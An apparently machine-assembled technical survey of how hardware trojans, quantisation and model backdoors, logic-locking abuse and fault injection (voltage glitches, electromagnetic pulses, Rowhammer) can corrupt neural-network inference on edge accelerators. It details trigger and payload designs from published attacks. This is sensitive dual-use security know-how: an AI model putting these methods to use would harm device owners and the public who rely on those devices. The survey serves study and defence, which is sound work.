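# Hardware Trojans and Adversarial Inputs as Threats to Machine Learning on Edge and Embedded Devices

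## How a model runs on an edge device and where it can be attacked

Edge machine learning means running a trained model on or near the device that collects the data, instead of sending the data to a data centre and waiting for an answer. Edge devices include doorbell cameras that recognise faces, car computers that read road signs, and battery-powered sensors that check factory motors for unusual vibration. Running a trained model on new data is called inference, to distinguish it from training, which usually happens beforehand on much larger computers.

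Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues (2019), in *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks*, give four reasons for keeping inference local. A hospital may be legally barred from sending patient data elsewhere. Transmitting raw data can use more energy than processing part of it locally. Drones and self-driving cars need results sooner than a network can return them. Some instruments produce more data than is practical to store.

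An attacker can make an edge device give wrong answers by tampering with its circuits or its data. A hardware trojan is a hidden, malicious change made to a circuit before the device goes into use. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered so that a model gives a wrong answer even though it is working as built. An attacker can also combine the two, for instance with a circuit that stays idle until a particular mark appears in the camera image. The parts of the system each attack can reach depend on the path an image takes from the lens to the decision and on who has had access to the equipment.

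### A classifier small enough to check by hand

A neural network's computation is mostly multiplication and addition. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed during inference. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and often replaces a negative result with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input, and the array of activations that one layer passes to the next is a feature map. The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the device picks the class with the highest logit.

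Image classifiers commonly have millions of weights, but an example with eight can show most of what matters here. Suppose a device has reduced a camera image to four numbers, (6, 4, 3, 5), and has to choose between "stop" and "go". The "stop" weights are (2, 1, −1, 1), the "go" weights are (1, 2, 1, −1), and there is no bias.

- stop: 6×2 + 4×1 + 3×(−1) + 5×1 = 12 + 4 − 3 + 5 = 18
- go: 6×1 + 4×2 + 3×1 + 5×(−1) = 6 + 8 + 3 − 5 = 12

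The device answers "stop" by a margin of 6. To make it answer "go", an attacker has to overcome that margin, and can do so at any point that affects the final scores. Setting the first "stop" weight to 0 lowers the "stop" score to 6, while adding 7 to the finished "go" score raises it to 19. Either change alone makes the device answer "go".

### Eight-bit numbers

Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers. Edge devices often store weights and activations as 8-bit integers, which take a quarter of the memory and need simpler circuits. The conversion is called quantisation. At Google, Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, set out a scheme that rests on one formula:

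r = S × (q − Z)

Here r is the real value, q is the stored integer, S is a positive number called the scale, and Z, the zero point, is the integer that represents the real value 0. This representation has to be exact because networks routinely pad image borders with zeros.

Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, which covers the company's current software for on-device models, represents weights as integers from −127 to 127 and fixes their zero point at 0. For a group of weights whose largest magnitude is 1.27, the scale is therefore 1.27 ÷ 127 = 0.01. A weight of 0.734 in that group becomes 0.734 ÷ 0.01 = 73.4, which rounds to 73, and the device then computes as if the weight were 0.73. The rounding error for any value within the range is at most half the scale, here 0.005.

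Activations run from −128 to 127, and their zero point may lie anywhere in that range, so a layer whose outputs are never negative can use all 256 levels for them. The zero point for weights is fixed at zero, because a nonzero one would force the device to compute an extra correction term at every inference. The current specification also allows a separate scale for each output channel of a layer. Jacob and colleagues used one scale for a whole array of weights and found that channels with very different ranges were a common cause of lost accuracy in small models.

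To compute a layer, the circuit multiplies 8-bit inputs by 8-bit weights. Each product can be as large as 16,256, too big for 8 bits, so the circuit adds the products up in a 32-bit register called the accumulator. It adds the bias, also at 32 bits, and multiplies the total by a constant M = S₁S₂/S₃, which combines the scales of the weights, the inputs and the outputs. It then rounds the result and clamps it to the 8-bit range. The toolchain, the software that converts a trained model into a form the chip can run, calculates M in advance and expresses it as an integer multiplication followed by a bit shift, so the chip doesn't need floating-point arithmetic. If the small classifier's inputs and weights both had a scale of 0.1 and its outputs a scale of 0.02, with all zero points at 0, M would be 0.5. The accumulated totals of 18 and 12 would become outputs of 9 and 6, and "stop" would still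 have the higher score.

### From the lens to the decision

The camera sensor turns light into pixel values, and a processor crops the picture, resizes it and rescales the values to the model's input range. An attacker with no access to the device can alter the scene in front of the camera, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. Someone who controls the camera cable or the preprocessing software can alter the pixels after capture.

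The prepared image goes into memory, which already holds the weights. On larger devices this is usually a separate chip, because the weights and feature maps are too large to fit on the accelerator, the circuit that does the network's arithmetic quickly and at low energy. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, point out that a separate memory puts valuable data outside the accelerator chip. An attacker who can tap the wires between the two can read and change the traffic. Attackers can also flip single bits in the memory itself. Inference does not rewrite the weights, so one corrupted weight can affect every later image until someone reloads the model.

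The published design of NVIDIA's open accelerator, NVDLA, shows how data moves through an accelerator. NVDLA's *Unit Description* divides its main pipeline into five stages: a load unit, a buffer, a sequence controller, the multiply units and an accumulator. The load unit brings image data, weights and feature maps into the core. The buffer holds them close to the multiply units, and the sequence controller feeds them out in order. An attacker who had compromised the circuit could therefore make the load unit substitute a value or fetch the wrong one, alter the buffer's contents, or change the order of operations. A general-purpose processor sets up each stage by writing configuration data to it, so an attacker who had compromised the controlling software could target that data without altering the circuit.

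In the small classifier, the accumulator for "stop" holds 12, 16, 13 and then 18 as the four products are added, while the accumulator for "go" holds 6, 14, 17 and then 12. "Go" is ahead after three products, and the fourth puts "stop" ahead. A circuit that dropped the fourth product would therefore output "go" even with every pixel and weight intact, and a check of the stored model would find nothing wrong.

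NVDLA's *Hardware Architectural Specification* describes separate engines that then apply the activation function and pooling, which shrinks a feature map by summarising neighbouring values. The result typically goes back to memory, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. Lee and colleagues list trojans from the research literature at nearly every point on this loop: in the weights at circuit level, in the arithmetic, in the clock, in the connections between processing elements, and in the memory controller as it writes activations back.

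Models run in much the same way on small devices. The Ethos-U55, an accelerator for microcontrollers, has a load unit, a decoder for compressed weights, a shared buffer and an engine that performs between 32 and 256 multiply-and-add operations per clock cycle (Arm, 2020). It works alongside the microcontroller's own memory, so an attacker may have no external memory bus to tap.

The model's final output is a few logits. The device compares them, and other software acts on the result by unlocking a door, sounding an alarm or applying a brake. Interfering at this stage is efficient because there are so few numbers to change. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) puts the harmful half of its attack here. Whether a wrong logit does any damage depends on the rest of the system. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) stresses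 that a deployed model is one component among sensors, storage and other software. A second sensor that disagrees with the camera may be enough to stop the error from spreading.

### Who handles the product

Few companies make all of this themselves. At least six kinds of supplier can contribute to an edge device before its first use, though one firm may fill several roles.

| Actor | What it handles | What it could change |
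|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The trained weights | The weights, so as to hide behaviour in them |
| IP core supplier | A finished circuit design that others build into a larger chip | The circuit inside that block |
| Design house | The complete chip design and its layout | Any block, or the wiring between blocks |
| Toolchain author | The software that converts models and circuit descriptions | The stored integers, their place in memory, the circuit configuration |
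| Foundry | The layout files and the manufacturing | The layout, just before production |
| Integrator | The board, the sensor, the firmware and the loading of the model | Parts, firmware or weights |

Researchers of hardware attacks worry most about two of these, outside IP cores and outsourced foundries. Lee and colleagues name them as the growing risks, and Rahaman, Paria and colleagues name the same two entry points in *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses*. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes the usual set-up. Vendor A designs a chip with help from vendor B, a foundry or an IP supplier. B tampers with the circuit before fabrication, and A tests the finished chips before selling them. In this attack, the tampering passes A's tests because it makes the multiply-and-add unit wear out early, so errors appear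 only later, during use.

A company that trains its own model is still vulnerable if an outside manufacturer deploys it. Amgain and colleagues consider one victim who downloads a model from a public repository and another who trains one in-house. Both send the model to an outside manufacturer for deployment. The in-house owner trusts the model, so nobody inspects it, and the manufacturer can adjust the weights and the circuit to fit each other. The risk is similar with an FPGA, a chip whose circuit the user configures after manufacture, because a malicious toolchain can corrupt the map that assigns weights to the chip's memory blocks.

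Quantisation is another point in the toolchain that can be attacked, because it changes every weight, possibly after the developer has finished testing the model. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes an attack that exploits the truncation errors in the 8-bit weights. Smith and Ingram cite several studies in which the side effects of conversion activate the harmful behaviour, so tests of the original floating-point model can miss it.

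A related attack has occurred outside the laboratory. Smith and Ingram report that investigators found more than 100 malicious models on the repository Hugging Face in early 2024. Those files carried ordinary malware that ran when a user loaded them. The finding is evidence that a public repository can deliver a hostile file, but not that anyone has distributed a model with doctored classifications to match a doctored chip. Amgain and colleagues concede that such incidents have not been widely observed on deep-learning accelerators.

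Once the device is in service, different people can reach it, and Isakov and colleagues sort them by how close they get. A passer-by can use the normal channels, the sensor or the network, and a more patient observer can time the device's responses. Someone standing near it can record its power use or radio emissions. These are side channels, physical effects that leak information about a computation. An attacker who opens the case can probe the wires on the circuit board. Opening the chip itself requires a specialised laboratory, and attackers often ruin several devices before they succeed.

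### Why a camera on a pole is not a server

An edge device may be mounted on a pole, where an attacker can reach it more easily than a server in a locked data centre. The attacker can also usually buy an identical device and practise the attack on it first.

Custom chips add to the exposure. Amgain and colleagues leave commercial CPUs and GPUs out of their threat model and argue that tight energy limits push edge products towards specialised accelerators, whose makers often outsource production. This applies to only part of the field. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives microcontroller boards as its examples of very small machine-learning devices. One is the DISCO-F746NG, with 340 kilobytes of memory and a 216 MHz clock. The same comparison lists a Samsung Galaxy S24 phone with 8 gigabytes, more than 20,000 times as much memory. The phone can run much the same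 protections as a laptop. On the microcontroller, encryption and monitoring use memory that the model could otherwise use, and Huckelberry and colleagues judge that the most constrained devices cannot run robust network protocols such as TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic.

Edge devices are also hard to update. A battery-powered sensor in a remote place may keep the same weights for years, and no software update can remove a circuit from silicon. The update channel is also a target. Huckelberry and colleagues scored attacks with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry severity scale that runs to 10. Malicious model updates and interception of network traffic scored highest, at 7.5, while adversarial inputs and backdoors in the weights scored 4.2. Attacks that need physical contact score lower on this scale, and the survey assumed physical contact for most of its entries,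 so the gap partly reflects that assumption.

Some properties of accelerators and neural networks make attacks harder. Lee and colleagues note that accelerators run a fixed schedule, so their timing reveals little about individual values, and that many multipliers working at once make power measurements harder to interpret. Neural networks also tolerate small random errors fairly well, so an attacker has to choose changes carefully, which usually requires knowledge of the model.

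### What attackers aim for and what they know

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by goal. An attack on integrity makes the model give wrong predictions, an attack on availability keeps users from getting timely answers, and an attack on privacy extracts the model or its training data. Hardware trojans can serve any of these goals, but wrong predictions are the main concern here. An integrity attack is targeted if the attacker needs a particular wrong answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. This distinction doesn't apply to the small classifier, because it has two classes and so only one possible wrong answer for each input.

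NIST treats attacks on the platforms that run models as a matter for traditional cybersecurity. Its list of attacker capabilities covers control of training data, labels, model parameters, test inputs and source code, and the ability to send queries, but not the ability to alter a circuit. Its terms for an attacker's knowledge are easier to apply to hardware. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send inputs and read the outputs, and a grey-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two.

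Hardware attacks require a distinction between what the attacker knows about the circuit and what the attacker knows about the model. A foundry may have the full layout of an accelerator without knowing which model it will run. Lee and colleagues observe that neural networks, unlike encryption, have no single standard algorithm that an attacker could assume. In Amgain and colleagues' scenarios, the manufacturer has the circuit, the weights and a handful of clean images, which are assumed to be available because a vendor needs a few samples to check its product.

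An attacker who buys a device can at first see only the model's inputs and outputs, but may be able to copy the model. Lee and colleagues describe an attack on a commercial edge accelerator in which researchers chilled the host processor's memory, restarted the processor abnormally and read out enough data to rebuild a working copy of the model. A less invasive method is to collect the device's outputs for many inputs and use them to train an imitation, called a surrogate model. Isakov and colleagues note that adversarial inputs are much easier to find when the attacker has the model.

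Two figures recur in the experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the system classifies correctly, so 940 correct out of 1,000 is 94%. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that get the answer the attacker wants. If 480 of 500 altered "stop" images are classified as "go", it is 96%. Neither figure means much alone. A chip that answered "go" to everything would have a 100% attack success rate, but its clean accuracy would be so low that it would fail the buyer's first test. The designer of a hidden attack therefore tries to keep clean accuracy unchanged. The measured success rate also depends on the hardware used in the test. The altered model of Amgain and colleagues classifies even the attacked images correctly on hardware without a Trojan, so testing the model file alone would give a success rate near zero.

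## What a hardware trojan is and how it corrupts inference

A hardware trojan is a circuit change made with harmful intent, concealed from the buyer and inserted before the device goes into use. Published definitions stress different parts of this description. The shortest, from Tehranipoor's *Hardware Trojan* (2021), is "a malicious addition or modification to the existing circuit elements", which covers intent but not concealment. *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023) adds that the function is hidden and missing from the specification, and that it can enter at any phase of the supply chain. *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (2022) also defines trojans by reference to the specification. That test is hard to apply because a specification lists what a chip should do but rarely everything it must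 not do.

Most trojans have a trigger, which detects a certain condition, and a payload, which causes the harm once that condition holds. Until then the chip behaves normally. In the small classifier from the previous section, the payload could be an adder that adds 7 to the finished "go" score, so that "go" wins by 19 to 18 whenever the trigger fires. Adding 6 would only tie the scores and leave the answer to the device's tie-breaking rule.

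### Triggers that watch signals and triggers that count

A combinational trigger fires when certain signals inside the chip take certain values at the same moment. In the simplest example in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026), the trojan inverts one wire whenever two other wires both carry a 1. A sequential trigger fires after a series of events over several clock cycles, so it needs storage, often a counter.

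The "time bomb" is a common sequential design. It fires when a k-bit counter reaches its highest value, 2^k − 1. If the counter advances at every tick of a 100 MHz clock, a 32-bit version fires after 43 seconds, which a tester might wait out. Adding 16 bits extends the delay to about 33 days, longer than any production test would run.

Some trojans have no trigger and are always on. Their payload can't change the chip's normal outputs, or the first functional test would expose it. It could instead, for instance, leak data through small changes in current or temperature. An always-on trojan in an accelerator may be able to alter outputs slightly, since a buyer could attribute a small loss of accuracy to quantisation.

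### How researchers classify trojans

In *Trustworthy Hardware*, Karri, Rajendran and colleagues proposed a taxonomy of hardware trojans as a first step towards understanding the threat. Trust-Hub's *Trojan Taxonomy*, which accompanies a widely used public collection of infected test circuits, sorts trojans by the five attributes below and by physical characteristics such as size and whether the trojan alters the chip's layout. The examples in the right-hand column apply the scheme to an accelerator.

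| Attribute | Main options | Example in an accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion phase | Specification, design, fabrication, testing, assembly | An IP core supplier alters the multiply unit during design |
| Abstraction level | System, development environment, register-transfer, gate, layout, physical | A compromised tool writes extra logic into the circuit description |
| Activation | Always on, or triggered by time, physical conditions, user input or another component's output | A counter of inferences reaches a set number |
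| Location | Processor, memory, input/output, power supply, clock | Extra logic sits in the unit that produces the logits |
| Effect | Changed function, degraded performance, leaked information, denial of service | The payload raises one logit |

The abstraction level is the form the design is in when the attacker changes it. At register-transfer level, engineers describe a circuit as stored values and the operations on them, much as in a program. At gate level, the design is a list of logic gates and the wires that join them, and at layout level, it is a set of shapes to print on silicon.

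An attacker's place in the supply chain largely determines the design level at which they can insert a trojan. An IP core supplier can hide one in a few lines of register-transfer code, and everyone who later buys the core receives it. According to *Information Flow Tracking Methods*, earlier insertion generally takes fewer resources and has a wider reach. A foundry has only the finished layout. According to *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019), it can add components, remove them or replace them with altered ones. To add a trojan, it must find room for the extra gates and run a wire from the payload to, or close to, the signal it wants to corrupt.

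Attackers also prefer parts of a design that are rarely active. *TrojanLoC* (2025) describes trojans in small modules whose signals seldom change, where simulation and testing are weakest. An accelerator's arithmetic core is active during every inference, so control logic and rarely used modes are better places to hide a trojan. To alter the logits directly, an attacker must still connect the payload to a frequently active part of the circuit.

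### What a hardware trojan is not

A design bug can produce the same wrong answer as a trojan, but only the trojan is inserted deliberately. Manufacturing defects are also accidental, and according to Gebali (2024), a typical defect behaves like a wire stuck at 0 or 1, while a trojan is triggered by a combination or sequence of internal states. An investigator cannot measure intent on a test bench and has to infer it from evidence such as logic that serves no specified purpose and activates only under an unusual condition.

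Access built openly into a chip is not a hardware trojan, because a trojan must be concealed. Many chips, for example, have a debug port through which engineers can read and change internal values. A documented port may be a serious weakness, but the buyer knows about it and can disable or guard it. The same port would be a trojan if the designer had hidden it and kept the password for later misuse.

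A model backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model's weights that a trigger activates. Machine-learning researchers often call these backdoors trojans too. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) divides "neural network Trojans" into five groups, based on the data, the model, software libraries, individual neurons and the hardware. Moving the model to another machine helps distinguish a backdoor from a hardware trojan, because a backdoor wholly in the weights moves with the file, while a trojan wholly in the circuit stays in the original machine.

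Fault injection means forcing errors in a chip while it runs, for instance with a brief voltage dip. The circuit is sound, and the attacker has to act on the device during use. A trojan can cause the same arithmetic error without an attacker nearby.

### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

Factory tests mainly check for accidental defects, such as a stuck wire, which is detected when a test fails to change its value. But a trojan can leave every original wire working. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) notes that a device whose trojan has a rare trigger can still pass a normal functional test.

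The rarity is easy to calculate in an idealised case. Suppose a trigger compares n bits with a stored pattern, and every test sets those bits at random. A single test matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The chance that at least one of N independent tests matches is

P = 1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−N/2ⁿ)

A 32-bit trigger has 2³², or about 4.29 billion, possible values. For a billion random tests, N/2ⁿ = 0.233 and P = 0.21, so they have about a 21% chance of setting off the trojan. A 50% chance would take almost 3 billion tests. With a 64-bit trigger, a billion tests have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of setting it off.

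If the small classifier stored its four inputs as 8-bit integers, a trojan activated by one exact set of four values would have a trigger of only 32 bits. Even so, a test set of 10,000 random inputs would have only about a two-in-a-million chance of including it.

In real signals, neighbouring pixels resemble each other and some wires rarely change, so the chance of a match can be far above or below 2⁻ⁿ. An attacker can exploit this by combining rare values. Four independent wires that each carry a 1 in only 1% of tests will all carry a 1 together once in 100 million tests on average, and a trigger circuit needs very little logic to detect that. A tester can also exploit the unevenness by aiming tests at rare states instead of drawing them at random.

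A rare trigger is also a problem for the attacker. A camera that processes 30 images a second and makes one random 32-bit comparison per image would take about four and a half years on average to find a match. The attacker therefore needs a trigger that testers are unlikely to reach but that will fire in the field. The attacker can design the trojan to fire on a particular image and then show the device that image. The attacks below instead use a counter or a statistical quirk of the network's values.

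### FINN-Tro: a counter added by the compiler

FINN is an open-source framework that turns a quantised network into a circuit for an FPGA and gives each layer its own hardware. Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026), in *FINN-Tro*, modified FINN to add a trojan to the circuits it produces. They assume the attacker controls part of the compiler but has neither the trained model nor its training data. Such an attacker might be a rogue employee or someone who has broken into the supply chain.

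The trojan sits in the last matrix-vector unit, the block that computes the logits. The compromised compiler marks this block while choosing hardware for each layer, then adds code to the C++ description that other tools use to build the circuit. It does not change the user's model file or weights. In the finished accelerator, the altered block stores its results in a small internal buffer until it has the full set of logits, changes them if the trigger has fired, and passes them to the block that picks the highest.

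The trigger counts inferences and fires either at every Nth one (periodic mode) or at the Nth one, after which it stays on (persistent mode). The payload can add a fixed amount to one class's logit, subtract that amount with a floor at zero, or swap the logits of two classes. Ahmed and colleagues set N to 5 and the amount to 255, which is large enough for the addition to force the answer to class 3.

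The tests ran all six combinations on a PYNQ-Z1, a small FPGA development board, at 100 MHz. One network classified handwritten digits from MNIST and the other classified small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Without a trojan, the accelerators reached 92.96% accuracy on MNIST and 84.19% on CIFAR-10. With persistent addition, accuracy fell to 10.12% and 10.00%, about what a device scores if it gives the same answer to every image, since both data sets have ten classes.

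The periodic results can be checked against the persistent runs. If the payload affects exactly one image in five, accuracy should be four-fifths of the clean accuracy plus one-fifth of the accuracy on attacked images. The persistent runs attack nearly every image, so their accuracy can be used for the attacked images. For addition on MNIST, the predicted accuracy is 0.8 × 92.96 + 0.2 × 10.12 = 76.39%, and the accuracy measured on the board was 76.20%. The table repeats the calculation for every payload.

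| Payload | Data set | Persistent: measured | Every fifth image: predicted | Every fifth image: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | MNIST | 10.12% | 76.39% | 76.20% |
| Addition | CIFAR-10 | 10.00% | 69.35% | 69.80% |
| Swap | MNIST | 74.74% | 89.32% | 89.67% |
| Swap | CIFAR-10 | 68.97% | 81.15% | 81.38% |
| Subtraction | MNIST | 84.33% | 91.23% | 91.43% |
| Subtraction | CIFAR-10 | 78.84% | 83.12% | 83.29% |

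Every prediction is off by less than half a percentage point, so the trojan appears to do little beyond what it was designed to do. The other persistent figures also make sense. A swap spoils the answers for two of the ten classes, which removes about a fifth of the correct answers. Subtraction reduces accuracy less because it suppresses only class 3, and an image that the clean network wrongly put in class 3 may now get the right label.

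The trojans added little circuitry. An FPGA builds its logic from look-up tables, small configurable elements that can each replace a few gates, and stores single bits in flip-flops. The trojans added at most 6.71% more look-up tables and 7.49% more flip-flops to the MNIST design, and at most 2.50% and 3.98% to the larger CIFAR-10 design. Throughput fell by no more than 3.5%. Reported power stayed within 11 milliwatts of the clean designs' 1.6 and 2.1 watts, and most of the infected designs drew slightly less than the clean ones. A user with only the infected design would have no reason to find its size, speed or power odd.

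FINN's built-in check simulates the generated circuit on one input and compares the output with a reference. The circuit resets each time the check runs, so the inference counter never gets past one, and a trojan that waits for the fifth inference never fires, however many different images the user tries. With this check, a counter is therefore harder to catch than a 32-bit match, where every extra test slightly raises the chance of detection.

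Running five images in a row without a reset, or measuring accuracy on the board, would expose this version at once. Ahmed and colleagues chose a small N to demonstrate the gap and point out that a real attacker could pick a larger one. On the CIFAR-10 design, which handles 1,995 images a second, a 32-bit inference counter would run for about 25 days before triggering the trojan. In periodic mode with N at 1,000, forcing class 3 would lower the MNIST network's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, too little for a buyer to notice. Ahmed and colleagues didn't build either variant, but both would use the same circuit with a different constant.

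With a counter as the trigger, the attacker can't easily choose which image the trojan affects. A counter is therefore good enough for sabotage, where any wrong answer will do, but a poor way to get one particular person past a face-recognition lock.

### Triggers taken from the network's own values

A trojan can also monitor the activations inside the network, rather than count images, and trigger when one of them is unusually large or small. Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan (2019) used this trigger in their Input Interception Attack, described in *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures*. Their attacker is a contractor who turns a trained network into hardware. The contractor knows the network and has 100 validation images, supplied by the owner for checking the finished design.

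The contractor runs those images through the design, records the outputs of one layer and measures their spread, usually as the standard deviation, σ. If the values follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 0.27% lie more than 3σ from the average. The trigger is any value between 3σ and 4σ from the average, which in the example layer means 1,833 to 1,943 or −1,906 to −1,746. Such values are rare, but the contractor has evidence that they occur.

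When any value in the layer enters the band, the payload replaces the next image with one stored in the chip. The network classifies the stored image correctly, and the device reports the result as if it described the scene in front of the camera. The trojan then resets itself. Every layer computes correctly throughout, so a check on the arithmetic alone would find no error.

Of 1,000 images, 20 (2%) set off the trojan. On the digit network, the trojan needed 0.9% more look-up tables and slowed each inference by 0.03%. On the CIFAR-10 network, it needed about 2% more look-up tables. Odetola and colleagues report no accuracy figures, but a trojan that replaces 20 images in 1,000 can lower accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Like FINN-Tro, it would also go unnoticed by a tester who resets the circuit after every image, because the image that fires the trigger still gets its correct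 answer.

The 2019 paper suggests splitting the network among unrelated contractors as one defence, so that none of them sees enough to design an effective trigger. Members of the same group later published an attack on that arrangement, *FeSHI* (Odetola, Khalid and colleagues, 2021). It assumes that a trusted party builds the first and last layers, and that the attacker builds only some of the middle ones and never sees an input image or a final answer. But the attacker needs sample input and output feature maps to test those middle layers, and these samples are enough to estimate the spread of values. When the researchers split 1,000 digit images into sets of 100, the 3σ limits for each set stayed within 2.5% of those for all 1,000.

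FeSHI has three forms of trigger. The layer-wise form compares every value in a layer's feature map with the chosen range, the channel-wise form compares one slice of the map, and the index-wise form compares a single value. In the first layer of LeNet, a small network for recognising digits, the three forms compare 3,456 values, 576 values and one value respectively. The whole region beyond 3σ is too wide for a layer-wise trigger, because it contains 0.27% of values, or about nine in an average image, and the trojan would fire almost constantly. The attacker therefore picks a narrower range, tests it on the sample feature maps, and tries another if the trojan fires too often.

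The payload sets part of the feature map to zero. LeNet was fairly resistant to this, as the following figures for its two main convolution layers show.

| Loss of accuracy wanted | Values set to zero in the first layer | Values set to zero in the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 38% |
| 50% | 67% | 63% |
| 90% | 92% | 88% |

In the main experiments, Odetola and colleagues zeroed 90% of the values. They ran five sets of 200 images with the trojan in the first layer and counted how often it fired. The layer-wise trigger fired 10 to 20 times per set, the channel-wise trigger 4 to 15 times and the index-wise trigger 0 to 5 times.

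Those rates weaken the claim that the attack is very hard to detect. If the layer-wise trojan fires on 5% to 10% of images and corrupts most of those answers, overall accuracy drops by several percentage points. The project owner has the original software model and could compare its answers with the chip's. The index-wise form, which fires on at most 2.5% of images, would be much easier to miss.

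The trojan also needs more hardware than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports an increase of up to 2% in look-up tables, but the detailed results for LeNet show 5.2% to 6.8% for the basic attack. Processing time rose by as much as 7.15% when the trojan checked all 3,456 values of the first layer. Checking all of them took 5.8% more look-up tables and checking only one took 5.3% more, so most of the added logic probably belongs to the payload, not the comparison.

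A careful buyer might test the design with unusual inputs chosen to produce extreme values. To counter this, a second version of FeSHI stores five ranges and uses a small pseudo-random generator to pick one for each image, so an extreme value that activates the trojan on one image may not do so on another. The researchers suggest that the owner give contractors validation data unrelated to the real images. The contractor can still check the arithmetic, but would set the trigger to values that may never occur in use.

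### Two borderline cases

FINN-Tro begins as changed compiler software, but it is a hardware trojan because the resulting circuit has extra counters and adders that the user never asked for. Trust-Hub's scheme covers it under the "development environment" level. If a compromised compiler instead added harmful instructions to a program for an ordinary processor, the processor would carry them out exactly as specified, so that would be a software attack, close to what Jin and colleagues call a library-based Trojan.

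The definition is also harder to apply to an FPGA, because its circuit can be replaced. Its owner can remove the trojan by loading a clean configuration, and an attacker can load a new malicious one years after the sale. "Before the device goes into use" then has to mean before that particular circuit starts running.

A designer who doesn't trust the foundry can use logic locking, which adds key inputs to a chip so that it works correctly only with a secret key. This is meant to stop the foundry from selling extra copies. Many locking schemes make a wrong key corrupt only a tiny share of possible inputs, because frequent errors would help an attacker work out the right key. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) exploited this in *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* by searching for a wrong key whose few errors fall mostly on one class of image.

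The assumed attacker is a foundry that makes extra chips, activates them with this "trojan key" and sells them on the grey market. To find the key, the foundry keeps all the network's weights fixed and trains only the key, using wrong labels for the chosen class. It also needs a properly activated chip, bought on the open market, to observe how individual neurons respond.

Xu and colleagues simulated accelerators with one locked neuron. The attacker can choose when this neuron goes wrong but not by how much. The simulations on ResNeXt29, the largest of three networks, targeted two CIFAR-10 classes in separate trials. Accuracy for the chosen class fell by 69.5 and 78.6 percentage points, while the other classes lost 1.7 points on average. The attack was less precise on smaller networks. In one trial on a simple digit-recognition network, the chosen class lost 37 points and an unrelated class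 lost 22. Attempts to steer errors towards a particular wrong answer raised the likelihood of that answer by only 1.15 points on average.

No one built a chip for these experiments, and the trigger isn't rare. With ten equally common classes, a loss of 74 points in one class and 1.7 in each of the others lowers overall accuracy by about 9 points. A buyer who knew the model's expected accuracy would notice the drop, and Xu and colleagues concede that their trigger has limited stealth.

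Whether this is a hardware trojan depends on what counts as a change to the circuit. The foundry acts deliberately, secretly and before the sale, but it adds and removes no gates, so a microscope would show the same layout as on an untampered chip. However, the key determines what the locked neuron computes, just as a configuration determines what an FPGA computes, and with the wrong key the chip no longer performs its specified function. If the key counts as part of the circuit, this is a hardware trojan. Doctored weights still fall outside the definition, because a sound circuit multiplies them correctly.

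## Faults forced on a running device

Fault injection forces errors in a defect-free chip while it runs, so even a perfect inspection of the design would find nothing wrong. Unlike a trojan, it requires someone to physically access the device, or run code on it, at the time of the attack. The attacker must often also time the disturbance to coincide with a particular instruction or memory read.

### How a disturbance becomes an error

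A chip works in steps timed by its clock. During each step, signals pass through logic gates, and at the next tick the registers store the results. If the tick comes too early, a register may store a value that has not settled. An attacker who controls the clock signal can cause this by shortening one cycle. A brief voltage dip has a similar effect, because transistors switch more slowly at low voltage. Breier and Hou (2022) explain in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?* that a sudden change in voltage can also make the chip read wrong data from memory.

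To cause an electromagnetic fault, the attacker holds a small coil close to the chip and sends a short, high-voltage pulse through it. The changing magnetic field induces a voltage in the chip's wiring. By Faraday's law this voltage is −dΦ/dt, where Φ is the magnetic flux through a loop of wire, so a pulse that rises quickly has more effect than a slow one of the same strength. The field passes through ordinary plastic packaging. To cause a fault with a laser, the attacker first has to expose the silicon, because the packaging blocks the light. The light then creates a current in the transistors it hits, which can flip a bit.

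Rowhammer needs no equipment near the device. It works on DRAM, the main memory of computers and phones, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. A program that rapidly and repeatedly accesses the same memory row can disturb neighbouring rows enough to flip some of their bits. Newer DRAM is more vulnerable because its cells are closer together and hold less charge.

Software can sometimes cause voltage and clock faults too, because many processors let it adjust their voltage and clock speed to save energy. Breier and Hou describe CLKSCREW, an attack that pushed the processor of a Nexus 6 phone beyond its recommended limits and corrupted a random byte. *DeepBaR* (2024) cites CLKSCREW as a way to skip instructions remotely on ARM processors, the type used in most phones.

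### Skipped instructions and altered data

Some faults change what the processor does, and others change the numbers it works on. Faults of the first kind typically make the processor skip an instruction. *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (2014) describes electromagnetic pulses that corrupted instructions on their way to an ARM Cortex-M3 microcontroller. If the corrupted instruction does nothing useful, the effect is the same as a skip. In the small classifier, skipping the fourth multiplication for both classes would produce "go", just as a circuit that drops the fourth product does.

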